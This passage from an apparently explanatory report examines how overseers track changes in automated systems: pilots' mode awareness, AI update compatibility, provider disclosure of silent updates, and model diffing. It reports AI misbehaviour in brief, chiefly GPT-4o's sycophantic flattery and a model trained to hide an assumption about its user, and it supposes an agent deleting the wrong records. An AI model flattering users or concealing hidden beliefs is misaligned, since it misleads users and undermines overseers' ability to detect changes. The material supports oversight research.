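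Randomness in a model's answers complicates all these measures. If a model gives the right answer to each question 90 percent of the time, two runs of it will have a compatibility score of about 0.90. A null test like Kaplan's would show how many of the lost answers are due to chance. Sheng and Lu avoided the problem by making each model always choose its most probable next word, but most people don't use chatbots that way.

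### Old mistakes, different users and new abilities

A new version that stays close to the old one may keep its faults. The penalty on new errors largely avoids this, because it doesn't apply where the old version was wrong. Methods that imitate the old version carry more risk. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could pass on the old model's biases, though they did not test for this. When the old model was very weak, solving only 3 percent of a set of math problems, training its successor for compatibility reduced the successor's accuracy from 30 to 27 percent.

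Echterhoff and colleagues would nevertheless rather a new version that cannot give the right answer repeat the old wrong answer than give a different one, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. A clock that is always five minutes slow is still useful to someone who knows about it. But this argument applies only to mistakes that users recognize, and it does not justify keeping an error that the developer could correct.

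The score also gives every lost answer the same weight. An update that loses one answer in 1,000 scores 0.999 whether that answer was about comma placement or a fatal drug interaction. A developer could give dangerous cases more weight in training, or refuse to release a version that gets any of them wrong.

Users differ in which answers they rely on. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a skin-cancer system whose accuracy rises from 70 to 90 percent overall but falls to 60 percent for moles on the face. Most doctors would welcome the update, but a specialist in facial moles would not. The paper's method changes the training loss to give extra weight to the cases a particular user tends to see. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20 percent on average, and by about 300 percent for one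 user. Three of the ten users in that user's group got slightly worse results.

The "users" in these tests were mostly students whose records the researchers used for prediction, not people who relied on the system's advice. Personal versions would also make colleagues' advice about the system less reliable, as separately updated copies do at different hospitals. The tests did not measure this drawback.

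Compatibility is least useful for judging new abilities, because there are no old correct answers to preserve. Suppose an agent that could only suggest changes to a database gains the ability to make them. If its suggestions remain as good as before, the update can score a perfect 1 for compatibility even if the agent often deletes the wrong records. Its overseer may trust its actions because she trusted its suggestions, so she needs to treat the new ability as untested.

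Protecting old abilities can also hinder new ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies classifiers that learn additional categories with each update. Adding categories leaves less room between them, so a small shift in a boundary can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Keeping more room around the old categories prevents many of these errors but may make the model worse at recognizing the new ones.

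### Staying with a fixed version

Users can avoid the problem for a while by staying with a snapshot of the model, so that what they have learned about it remains useful. This can be better even when the new version is more accurate. In the payoff example, a user who takes 30 rounds to relearn the AI's errors loses 90 cents and needs another 450 rounds to earn it back. If incompatible updates arrive more often than every 480 rounds, she would do better to skip some of them.

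But a snapshot keeps the model's faults as well as its strengths. Someone who had pinned the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have kept getting flattery after OpenAI withdrew that version for everyone else. The overseer's convenience is a poor reason to leave a fault in place if it can hurt other people. Using a snapshot also doesn't stop the system prompt, tools and servers from changing.

Returning to an old version can be more disruptive than leaving it. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgments, while switching back lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's. An organization might switch back because older models often become cheaper, but staff who have adapted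 to the newer version would then have to relearn the old one's errors.

A snapshot is most useful for letting an organization choose when to update its model. Chishti and colleagues recommend that organizations write down what they need from a model and adopt an update only after it passes their own tests. In their example of a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95 percent of its tests, structured data must always follow the required format, and security checks must find no violations. Separate requirements matter because a model can fail at one task and still have a good average. In their trial with Claude models, database and login code remained stable across versions, while tasks that required a strict data format often broke.

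They acknowledge that they have no systematic way to choose the tests or set the thresholds. An organization also can't postpone the decision forever, because a hosted snapshot is available only until the developer retires it. Users may then have to move across several versions at once. This spares them relearning each version in between, but the new version may differ more from what they know.

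## Displays, demonstrations and training that helped people keep track

Compatible updates and fixed snapshots reduce how much overseers have to relearn, but people still have to notice the changes that reach them. Designers have proposed clearer displays, signals that people can feel, better training and side-by-side demonstrations. Researchers have tested only some of these proposals by comparing how many changes people miss with and without them.

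### How often pilots read the mode display

The standard remedy in an airliner is the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the pilot's main display that names the active modes in abbreviations such as "VNAV ALT." It shows every mode change, but it helps only pilots who look at it. Researchers can use eye tracking to measure how often pilots do.

Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reviews these studies for the FAA. In one, twelve professional pilots flew an hour-long trip from Amsterdam to London in a Boeing 737 simulator. Of the 418 mode changes across all the flights, pilots caused 247 and the automation caused 171. Pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds of 47 percent of the changes, and within 10 to 20 seconds of another 13 percent. They never checked the other 40 percent. They were no more likely to check changes they had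 made themselves than changes the automation had made.

These figures seem to describe individual pilots, since the pilot flying checked 56 percent of the changes and the other pilot 65 percent. A crew misses a change only if neither pilot looks. If each pilot checked independently of the other, the crew would miss about 15 percent of changes (0.44 × 0.35). The real share is probably higher, because events that keep one pilot busy tend to keep the other busy too.

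*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in the magazine AeroSafety World, quotes Boeing researchers who similarly found that 30 to 40 percent of changes on the annunciator go undetected, although a green box briefly highlights each one. FAA guidance suggests boxing and flashing a new label for a short time, such as ten seconds. On the simulated trip to London, more than a fifth of the checks came after a ten-second highlight would have disappeared.

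Other studies found that pilots spent 4.7 percent of their time looking at the annunciator in an Airbus A340 simulator, and that twenty experienced Boeing 747 pilots spent 2.5 percent. The 747 pilots' glances lasted 0.4 seconds on average, so even 2.5 percent amounts to about 225 glances an hour, or one every 16 seconds. A pilot who read the label at every glance could catch most changes fairly soon.

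The 747 pilots often looked at the mode annunciator without registering what it showed. Three times during the flight, the researchers made it show a mode that did not belong in that phase. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the wrong label, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed the error. The planted labels did not change how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who saw it flying normally had little reason to worry. But pilots can also respond poorly when a mode change does affect the flight. Rosenkrans describes a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The annunciator displayed each change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

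Even a direct look is therefore poor evidence that a pilot has understood. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* adds that the opposite error is possible, since people can know about something they never looked at directly. Memory tests help to separate looking from knowing. Sarter describes a study in which researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots and asked what they remembered. The pilots recalled altitude and airspeed accurately and could say that some mode was engaged, but often not which one.

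Pilots have good reason to watch altitude and airspeed more closely than the autoflight mode, because a wrong altitude is dangerous in any mode. But they may then notice a wrong mode late. In a December 2007 report that Rosenkrans quotes, a 737 hit another aircraft's wake during a turn, and the autoflight system dropped out of the mode that was steering it to the assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller intervened, by which time the aircraft had turned about 70 degrees too far.

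A label naming the model that wrote a chatbot's answer is also a kind of mode annunciator. If users read these labels no more reliably than pilots read their annunciators, many will miss a change of model even when it is clearly displayed.

### Signals at the edge of vision and on the skin

Pilots have to look directly at a label to read it, and they have to look directly at many other things in a cockpit too. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two experiments with signals that reach people who are looking elsewhere. In both, flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner and had to report mode changes they had not commanded, as well as other events such as nearby traffic. The researchers varied the workload, from letting the autopilot fly to managing the automation.

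In the first experiment, Nikolic and Sarter compared the ordinary annunciator with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. People readily detect movement and changes in brightness at the edge of their vision, even when they are not searching for them. Both alternatives raised the share of mode changes that pilots detected, and neither made them worse at flying or spotting traffic.

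Pilots with the peripheral signals still missed many changes. A follow-up study suggests this is partly because peripheral signals are much less effective against a moving background of similar colors, and modern cockpit displays are full of moving, colored symbols.

In the second experiment, Sklar and Sarter used a device like a small pager that vibrated on the wrist. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that 21 instructors took part. A third had only the visual display, a third only the vibration, and a third both. Pilots with only the visual display noticed 83 percent of the changes. Pilots who got the vibration noticed nearly all of them and responded faster, in about two seconds instead of five for one event and about a second sooner for most others. The advantage was greatest when pilots were busiest.

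This is good evidence that a display can prevent missed mode changes. The researchers compared separate groups, counted the changes each group missed instead of relying on whether pilots liked the new signal, and checked that the signal did not harm performance on other tasks. With only seven people in each group, though, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The size of the benefit on an airliner is also hard to predict. The instructors knew that reporting mode changes was part of their task, so even those with the ordinary display did well. Pilots on a real flight may miss more changes, so vibration could prevent more errors. But a pilot who has felt thousands of vibrations, nearly all of them for harmless changes, might start ignoring them, and a short simulator session cannot test for that. The instructors sometimes missed a vibration when the arm wearing the device was busy, and Sarter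 warned that the aircraft's own shaking could mask the signal. She also suggested using vibration in operating rooms and nuclear plants, where people's hands are often busy.

A signal is more useful if it indicates what has changed. In the first experiment, the color of the light distinguished two kinds of mode change. In the second, the location of the vibration, on the inner or outer wrist, distinguished them. Pilots confused the two kinds in one of 576 changes signaled by color and in seven of 168 (about 4 percent) signaled by vibration. The comparison slightly favors color, because pilots cannot misidentify a change they have missed. Both signals distinguished only two kinds of change, while a typical airliner has about 25 modes. A vibration could prompt a pilot to look at the annunciator, which would identify the mode.

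People can also feel which mode they are in if they have to select it with a physical action. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, asked people to edit text in a program with separate modes for inserting text and entering commands. Some changed modes with the keyboard and others with a foot pedal, and some also saw a visual indication of the mode. The pedal and the visual indication both reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more.

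A pedal suits a text editor because only the user changes the mode. It would not help with an indirect mode change, since the automation would switch modes while the pilot's foot stayed where it was. A vibration works for both kinds of mode change because the machine produces it.

### Displays of what the automation will do next

All these signals indicate that the mode has changed, but the consequences of a change may come much later, and the pilot has to work them out from memory. In the 747 experiment, for example, the crew received a new cruising altitude during the cruise and entered it in the flight computer. This switched the automation to VNAV ALT, a mode in which the aircraft does not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. The annunciator correctly showed "VNAV ALT", but a pilot who did not know this rule could read the label and still expect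 the aircraft to start descending by itself.

A predictive display would show the consequence, perhaps in a side view of the flight where the planned path slopes down toward the airport and the predicted path stays level past the point where the descent should begin. The pilot could see the mismatch well before that point without remembering the rule.

Woods and Sarter recommend a vertical display of this kind. They point to the moving map, which already shows an aircraft's route from above and lets pilots see at a glance where they are going and quickly spot trouble. They concede that a vertical version is much harder to design, because it has to show how the aircraft's height will change over distance and time.

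The case for concentrating on the vertical path is strong. In the incident reports that Trippe and Mauro analyzed, 48 of the 234 surprises involved an unexpected vertical path, more than any other type. More than two-thirds of these occurred as the aircraft was arriving at its destination. Often the crew had programmed something other than what they intended, and the automation had followed it exactly. A mode label cannot reveal this error because the mode is correct, so Trippe and Mauro also call for predictive displays, which can reveal it by drawing the predicted path. However, they based their argument on incident reports and did not test a display.

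Another approach is to reduce the number of modes. Rosenkrans describes a guidance system that Boeing designed from scratch. Its seven modes cover everything from taxiing to landing. Labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN" describe what the aircraft is doing, and a preview line shows new targets as the pilot enters them. Pilots would no longer have to memorize a separate set of rules for each mode.

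Simplifying an existing aircraft is harder. Woods and Sarter point out that airlines differ over which modes they use and which they teach as basic, so a mode that one airline considers clutter may be in routine use at another. Manufacturers also give different names to equivalent modes. No single company can fix this, and each has customers who want to keep the modes they know.

Money is another obstacle. *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) reports that a handful of redesigned interfaces have reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but that manufacturers have been slow to adopt them. A new interface can increase training costs, make the aircraft harder to certify, and prevent pilots from flying old and new models on a single qualification. Similar concerns about retraining influenced the design of the 737 MAX.

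Mumaw therefore proposes an "interpreter" display that airlines could add to existing cockpits. It shows in simple graphics what the automation is doing now and what it will do next, without changing the underlying modes. Mumaw describes only initial evaluation work on it. A stronger test would, like the vibration experiment, use separate groups of pilots and count the mode changes each group missed or misunderstood.

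### Teaching how the automation decides

Airlines can teach pilots the rules behind mode changes instead of changing the display. In practice they have often taught recipes, which are lists of steps that produce the right result in an ordinary situation. Training managers told Woods and Sarter, "We are forced to rely on recipe training much more than anyone likes." A recipe is quick to teach, but it works only until the situation differs from the one in the lesson. Managers also said they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the others in service. When training methods improved, airlines tended to shorten the course and keep the same standard.

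Trippe and Mauro propose teaching pilots four facts about each mode:

1. What the mode controls.
2. Where it gets its information about the aircraft.
3. Where it gets its targets.
4. What it does when it reaches a target.

Some pilots get the third fact wrong, according to the Boeing researchers whom Rosenkrans quotes. They assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan, which is not always true. A pilot who has only memorized recipes may never discover the mistake, because the recipes work anyway. If the 747 crews had known the fourth fact, they would have known not to expect a descent when they reached their new cruising altitude.

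This is a reasonable syllabus, but Trippe and Mauro offer it as a proposal. To find out whether it works better than recipes, researchers would have to randomly assign pilots to one course or the other, give both groups equal hours, and test them on situations neither course had covered. They would then need to repeat the test months later, since pilots may forget principles they seldom use. Trials like this are hard to find for airline pilots, and harder still for process plant operators, even though misunderstanding a plant's behavior did so much damage at Three Mile Island.

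The closest recent work is a NASA study, *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021). It assessed how well pilots monitored their flight path in a simulator before and after a course that taught monitoring as a cycle of sensemaking. Comparing the same pilots before and after can show whether they improved, but not by itself that sensemaking was the reason, because pilots may do better in a second session simply because they have already done one.

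Some of the experiments in Sarter's review suggest habits worth teaching. In one, the airspeed readings on the captain's and first officer's displays slowly drifted apart without warning. Of the six Airbus crews tested, those who spent more time checking the other pilot's display discovered the fault sooner. In another, researchers told twelve Airbus pilots that something was about to go wrong. The crews who then spread their attention in an orderly way diagnosed a fuel leak faster and more accurately.

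But these are correlations from small groups, and good pilots may both look around more and diagnose faults better. If so, teaching weaker pilots to move their eyes in the same way would achieve little. Airlines have begun to explore training in which an instructor can see where a trainee is looking. This could reveal a pilot who never looks at the annunciator, but it could also teach trainees to produce the glances an instructor wants to see. Those glances would not guarantee that trainees notice a problem, since half of the 747 pilots looked straight at a wrong label without realizing it was wrong.

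### Showing people how an updated agent differs

The automation discussed so far follows fixed rules. Solomon and colleagues tested a remedy for the other problem, an AI agent that changes between uses. They recruited 308 people online and analyzed results from the 280 who gave usable feedback and passed an attention check.

Each participant worked with an agent that moved around a small board. The agent gained 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava, and a tenth of a point for every step. Participants first played three games themselves, so they knew what good play looked like. They then watched the agent play and corrected any move they disagreed with. After each of the five rounds of corrections, the software offered to replace the agent with whichever of several ready-made alternatives best matched the participant's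 corrections so far.

An agent whose moves match someone's corrections on one board may play badly on others. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse, then randomly assigned them to one of four ways of learning about it.

| What participants saw after each update | People | Average satisfaction with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only a notice that the agent had changed | 69 | Not asked |
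| Old and new agents on the board they had just corrected | 62 | 4.98 |
| Old and new agents on a randomly chosen board | 76 | 4.61 |
| Old and new agents on the board where their scores differed most | 73 | 4.90 |

Participants who saw a demonstration could accept the new agent or keep the old one. The researchers checked each choice against the two agents' average scores on 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for those who saw a replay of the board they had corrected.

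The reported statistics imply that these percentages represent 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69. That gives the gap of about 31 percentage points a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The true margin is somewhat wider, because the researchers treated several choices by the same person as if they came from different people. Even so, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The largest-difference demonstrations helped people tell good updates from bad ones. Participants who saw them were better at catching harmful updates and also slightly better at recognizing updates that had improved the agent's average score. If the demonstrations had only made people more suspicious, they would have rejected more of the helpful updates too.

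The replay misled people because it covered only the board they had corrected. Participants who saw the replay recognized 89.8 percent of the improvements on that board, compared with 77.7 percent for those who saw the largest difference, but the replay group was often wrong about the other boards. Someone who reports a fault in a coding agent, receives a new version and tests only that fault could easily make the same mistake.

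The three groups' overall satisfaction scores did not differ significantly. The replay group gave the highest scores, 5.06 against 4.55 for the largest-difference group, when asked whether the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. They were right, since the replay showed exactly that. But a company that chose between the two demonstrations by surveying its users might well pick the one that led people to accept harmful updates.

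Better choices also produced better agents. By the end, the largest-difference group's agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group that had only a notice. The notice group had to take every update, so part of its disadvantage came from having no choice, regardless of what its members knew.

Finally, participants chose whether they or the agent would play one more round for a bonus. In the largest-difference group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who didn't. The other groups showed no such pattern, so their decisions to trust the agent had little to do with how good it was. The largest-difference group also delegated most often, but its lead over the replay and notice groups could have been due to chance.

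### From a board game to real work

The main difficulty in applying this method elsewhere is finding the revealing case. Solomon and colleagues' software found it by comparing the two agents' scores, which was possible because the game has a scoring rule. A developer who could score a medical assistant or a coding agent as reliably would already know whether an update had made it worse, and could withhold any update that did.

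The method is more useful when the developer can run both versions but doesn't know which result a particular user would prefer. Solomon and colleagues build on earlier work that selects situations where two agents act differently, which requires no scores. The overseer then judges which agent behaved better. This is less efficient because a difference may not matter. Two versions of a writing assistant could write every sentence differently and be equally good.

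A single extreme case can also mislead. If an update improves an agent slightly on 17 boards and ruins it on one, the demonstration would show the ruined board, and a person who judged by it would reject the update despite the other improvements. Whether that is a mistake depends on the agent's work. If an agent has access to a customer's database, its overseer may need to see the worst case most.

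Participants could quickly watch two short games side by side, but comparing two long programs could take an overseer hours, and she might overlook the one line that matters. The participants were also not experts, and they judged five updates in a session of about 25 minutes. It is unclear whether people would still study the demonstrations carefully after a year of frequent updates, most of them harmless.

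### Signals compete for attention

Every added signal takes some of the overseer's attention from the others. The flights from Amsterdam to London averaged about 35 mode changes an hour, 14 of them made by the automation. A wristband that vibrated for every change would go off about every 100 seconds, usually for a change that the pilot expected or had just made. If it vibrated only for the automation's changes, it would still go off about every four minutes.

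Displays can be improved by signaling only the changes that matter, but a designer then has to decide in advance which those are. Woods and Sarter discuss an automatic system that quietly compensates for a growing problem, such as ice on one wing, until it reaches its limit and hands a badly unbalanced aircraft to the crew. A sound whenever the system acted would be a constant nuisance, and an alarm at a fixed limit would often come too early or too late. Woods and Sarter recommend feedback that grows stronger in stages as the system works harder.

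Some experimental alarms indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Sarter's account of the vibration research mentions evidence that busy people make better decisions about whether to interrupt what they are doing with these alarms than with alarms that are only on or off.

Timing also involves a trade-off. In another experiment that Sarter cites, people who had to handle interruptions immediately did so promptly but made more errors in the task they had left, while those who could choose when to respond worked more accurately but risked leaving the interruption too long. An overseer of several AI agents faces this trade-off whenever an agent asks for approval, and the timing that suits routine file edits could be dangerous for a request to delete records.

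### States that nobody thought to display

A display can show only the states its designers have identified, and designers do not always know all the states their system has. Rosenkrans describes how researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins tried to identify the states of a regional jet's guidance system. They first built a software model of the system, connected it to a simulated cockpit, and asked engineers, pilots and human factors specialists to review how it behaved.

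The team then analyzed a simplified version mathematically. In model checking, a computer explores every combination of modes that a model can reach. In theorem proving, it tries to prove that a statement follows from the system's rules, for example that the display changes whenever the mode does. The analysis was only partial, but it found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects, and modes that gave the pilot no feedback. Designers who know about a hidden mode can label it or remove it.

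This kind of search needs a complete set of rules, which a language model does not have. Nobody could have designed a label for GPT-4o's sycophancy before recognizing it.

Demonstrations have an advantage here because they show behavior even when nobody has named the state behind it. A user who saw the old and new versions of GPT-4o respond to the same foolish business plan could have noticed the flattery without knowing the word for it. But someone would have needed to include a foolish plan in the test cases.

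## Disclosing changes to overseers

Overseers can compare two versions of a system only if they know there are two. Even a user with good test cases for GPT-4o would have needed a reason to run them in the last week of April 2025. Aviation regulators make sure that pilots hear about differences between versions of an aircraft, and they decide how much training each difference requires.

### How regulators grade differences between aircraft

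In the United States, the Flight Standardization Board compares a new or modified aircraft with one that pilots already know. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) sets out five levels of difference.

| Level | Minimum training | Check afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or revised manual pages | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course | A check on the system or task |
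| C | Practice with one system on a training device | A check on a similar device |
| D | Practice of whole maneuvers in real time on a more realistic device | A partial proficiency check covering the differences |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator | Usually a full proficiency check |

Level A is the closest to an AI company's release notes. The FAA accepts it for changes that pilots can easily see and deal with, or that would not reduce safety if pilots forgot about them. The FAA's examples include a radio panel in a new place and an engine mount that causes more vibration during descent. By that standard, a notice alone would not have been enough for the sycophantic GPT-4o, because the flattery was hard to recognize and a user who forgot the notice could have made a bad decision.

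The manufacturer proposes the training. Pilots selected by the board take the course, and the board then tests whether they can handle the differences. The 737 MAX still entered service with manuals and training that left out MCAS, because grading differences helps only when regulators know about them and take them seriously.

A law passed in December 2020 dealt with another weakness in these tests, the choice of pilots. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that evaluations of airliners must now include airline pilots with varying levels of experience alongside test pilots. A new first officer may need more training than a test pilot does.

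### Do trained pilots still confuse their aircraft?

Some airlines have the same pilots fly two types or variants of aircraft (mixed-fleet flying), which lets researchers study whether pilots confuse the two. PRISM's trade brief *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014) reprints the conclusions of Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens, who deliberately chose a hard case, in which a pilot flies only one of the two aircraft for six months and must then fly the other without refresher training. They looked for negative transfer, in which a habit that suits one machine causes an error in another, as when someone mistypes on a keyboard with a different layout.

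They found only a few cases, although they had concentrated on unusual situations, such as engine failures, where they most expected trouble. More cases appeared after a longer gap. The two aircraft had different procedures for an engine failure during takeoff, and the researchers believed that standardizing them would remove most of the variation they saw in the pilots' maneuvers.

This is encouraging, but both aircraft came from one manufacturer and had much in common. The result also doesn't show that graded training prevented errors. To show that, researchers would have to compare these pilots with others who had less training.

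In *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, Lyall and New (2005) sorted the risks of flying both the Boeing 767-400 and the 777 by their consequences. They marked potentially critical risks for further testing and left minor ones to procedures and training.

A list of differences can also omit something that pilots need. On March 20, 2009, the first officer of an Emirates Airbus A340 in Melbourne typed a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into a laptop. The laptop calculated takeoff speeds and engine power for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The aircraft ran past the end of the runway and struck a light and several antennas before it climbed away.

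According to the Australian investigators, flying several variants seems to make it harder for crews to develop a sense of a normal takeoff speed, because a figure that is reasonable for one variant may be wrong for another. The guidance on mixed-fleet flying did not explain how crews could check whether a figure was plausible. A pilot could therefore know every difference in controls and procedures and still lack the rough sense of scale needed to notice a typing error.

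IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, opposes mixed fleet flying altogether. Its *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015) argues that variations in handling, layout and procedures make it very hard for pilots to stay highly competent.

### What AI providers publish about changes

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to tell users about an update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine providers. Its Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, release notes and the retirement of old models. The providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points (44.4 percent), ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

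| Practice | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that users can pin to one fixed version | 5 |
| Describes behavior changes in particular versions | 4 (3 in the scorecard's own tally) |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags changes that affect safety | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1, in part |
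| Lets an outsider match the model being served to its safety evaluation | 0 |

Providers documented launches and prices much more consistently than changes in behavior. As a result, an overseer can often find out that a new version exists but not what to watch for.

Aliases cause another problem, which Abraham and Bucknall call alias drift. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Over the next 19 months, the company's release notes recorded ten releases under that name. A program that requested deepseek-chat throughout that time would have received a series of different models, even if its code never changed. A careful reader of the notes could have followed the changes, but someone who relied on the name would have seen no sign of them.

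Chatbot users get even less information. Seven of the providers also run a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated snapshot was answering.

The bottom row of the table matters because organizations use safety evaluations to decide how closely to supervise a model. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Programmers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to showing that the tested and served models are the same, since its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot. Even so, outsiders have to trust that the company is serving that snapshot with the same system prompt and filters.

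Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each package with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a changed package gets a different code. Together AI, another host, states the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers. Hosts can differ in other ways too, such as the content filters that Microsoft's Azure adds by default and OpenAI's own service does not have.

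One person scored the whole sample. A coauthor then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. This audit could catch unsupported or inconsistent scores, but it can't show whether a second person working independently would have given the same scores. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. A low score means that a provider publishes little and doesn't imply that it is secretly changing its models.

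Outsiders who want to check may also face legal obstacles. Six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

### What a useful notice would contain

An overseer can use a version number and a date to know when to be careful, but she also needs other information. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with a hypothetical system for emergency stroke care. The system examines brain scans and patient details, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist center, or waiting and reassessing. After eight months, the provider retrains the model because the hospitals' scanners have new software. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system also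 begins to recommend transfers more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a banner on the screen the doctor already uses, with the date of the update and the warning "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." A tap opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for which patients and in which direction. Managers receive a structured summary, and auditors receive a full record with test results and the reasons for the update.

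The banner would be more useful if it showed the direction of the change. When the doctor reads "May differ", she can't tell whether to question a recommendation to transfer or to wait. With "More transfers for patients over 75", which is also shorter, she would know which to check.

When a notice gives the date of a change and the group it affects, each detail can save the overseer work. She can start a new count of errors on that date, and she knows to look in that group. Counting the group's errors separately can greatly reduce the number of cases she has to verify.

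Ferrario and Hatherley also want a record that people have received the notice. In their example, a junior doctor who does not know about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system still met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff on the original version. Neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. An acknowledgment would help to establish who knew what, but a click proves only that the notice appeared on the screen. The 747 pilots looked straight at a wrong mode label without noticing the error, and a doctor could presumably click on a notice without taking it in.

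### Saying what changed and explaining why

The banner is a very short form of what Hatherley calls an update card, a document that describes how a new version of a system differs from the last. A card might list changes in accuracy, training data, known limitations and biases. It might also include whether the system now diagnoses a condition more readily.

Hatherley considers another kind of disclosure, the bi-factual explanation, which compares two actual outcomes. It would answer a question such as "Why did the system diagnose this patient with asthma, when the previous version gave a similar patient a different diagnosis?" More familiar explanations compare a real decision with an imagined one. For example, a loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her if she earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. That can help her understand the current version of the bank's system,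 but not why last month's version would have approved her at £30,000.

Hatherley objects to both update cards and bi-factual explanations. A developer that updates a system every other day could not realistically keep its cards current. The cards would also give busy people more to read, and would describe the model in general without explaining how its reasoning had changed. Bi-factual explanations address the reasoning but would probably only approximate it. Hatherley cites research in which existing explanation tools produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. A plausible but false explanation of an update could lead a doctor to trust a bad diagnosis.

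His complaint that update cards leave out the reasoning is less serious for oversight than for understanding, because an overseer mainly needs to predict where the system will fail. If she knows that the new version recommends too many transfers for elderly patients, she can check those recommendations without knowing which numbers in the model changed. She can also read the card before she sees a patient, whereas a bi-factual explanation helps only after someone notices that two outputs conflict.

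Cards have a different weakness, which is that they cannot warn of a change the developer has not noticed, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Searching for differences automatically

Model diffing is the automated search for differences between two models. It compares them broadly and reports whatever patterns it finds, whereas an ordinary test checks for a problem that someone has already thought of.

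*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that find differences between models using only their answers. The researchers gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the first method, another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software then groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in a sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables."

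In the second method, a separate "reader" model processes all the answers. A sparse autoencoder breaks the reader's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and software picks out the features that appear more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

The researchers tested each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. For every pair of answers, an AI judge decided whether the behavior was stronger in the model that the hypothesis named, stronger in the other model, or absent. If the hypothesis was right for r pairs and wrong for w pairs, then

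frequency = (r + w) ÷ 500 and accuracy = r ÷ (r + w).

Accuracy and frequency can differ greatly. In one trial, researchers compared a small Qwen model with a copy further trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gave harmful advice was 100 percent accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4 percent, or 17 of 500 prompts. A notice listing only the most common differences could omit the most important one.

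The methods also worked on a commercial product. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview released in September 2025 and found differences that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the first produced more useful descriptions. It identified tables, while the second identified the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table.

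Both methods failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman but not to reveal this assumption. The methods found only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to show the assumption, and even on those it did so rarely and inconsistently.

This is a serious limit, because overseers can't tell from the method's output what it missed. Rare behavior is especially easy to miss. If a behavior occurs on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37 percent chance of not showing it at all, and a single occurrence would not look like a pattern. Kempf and colleagues say their methods have not been tested enough to serve as safety audits by themselves.

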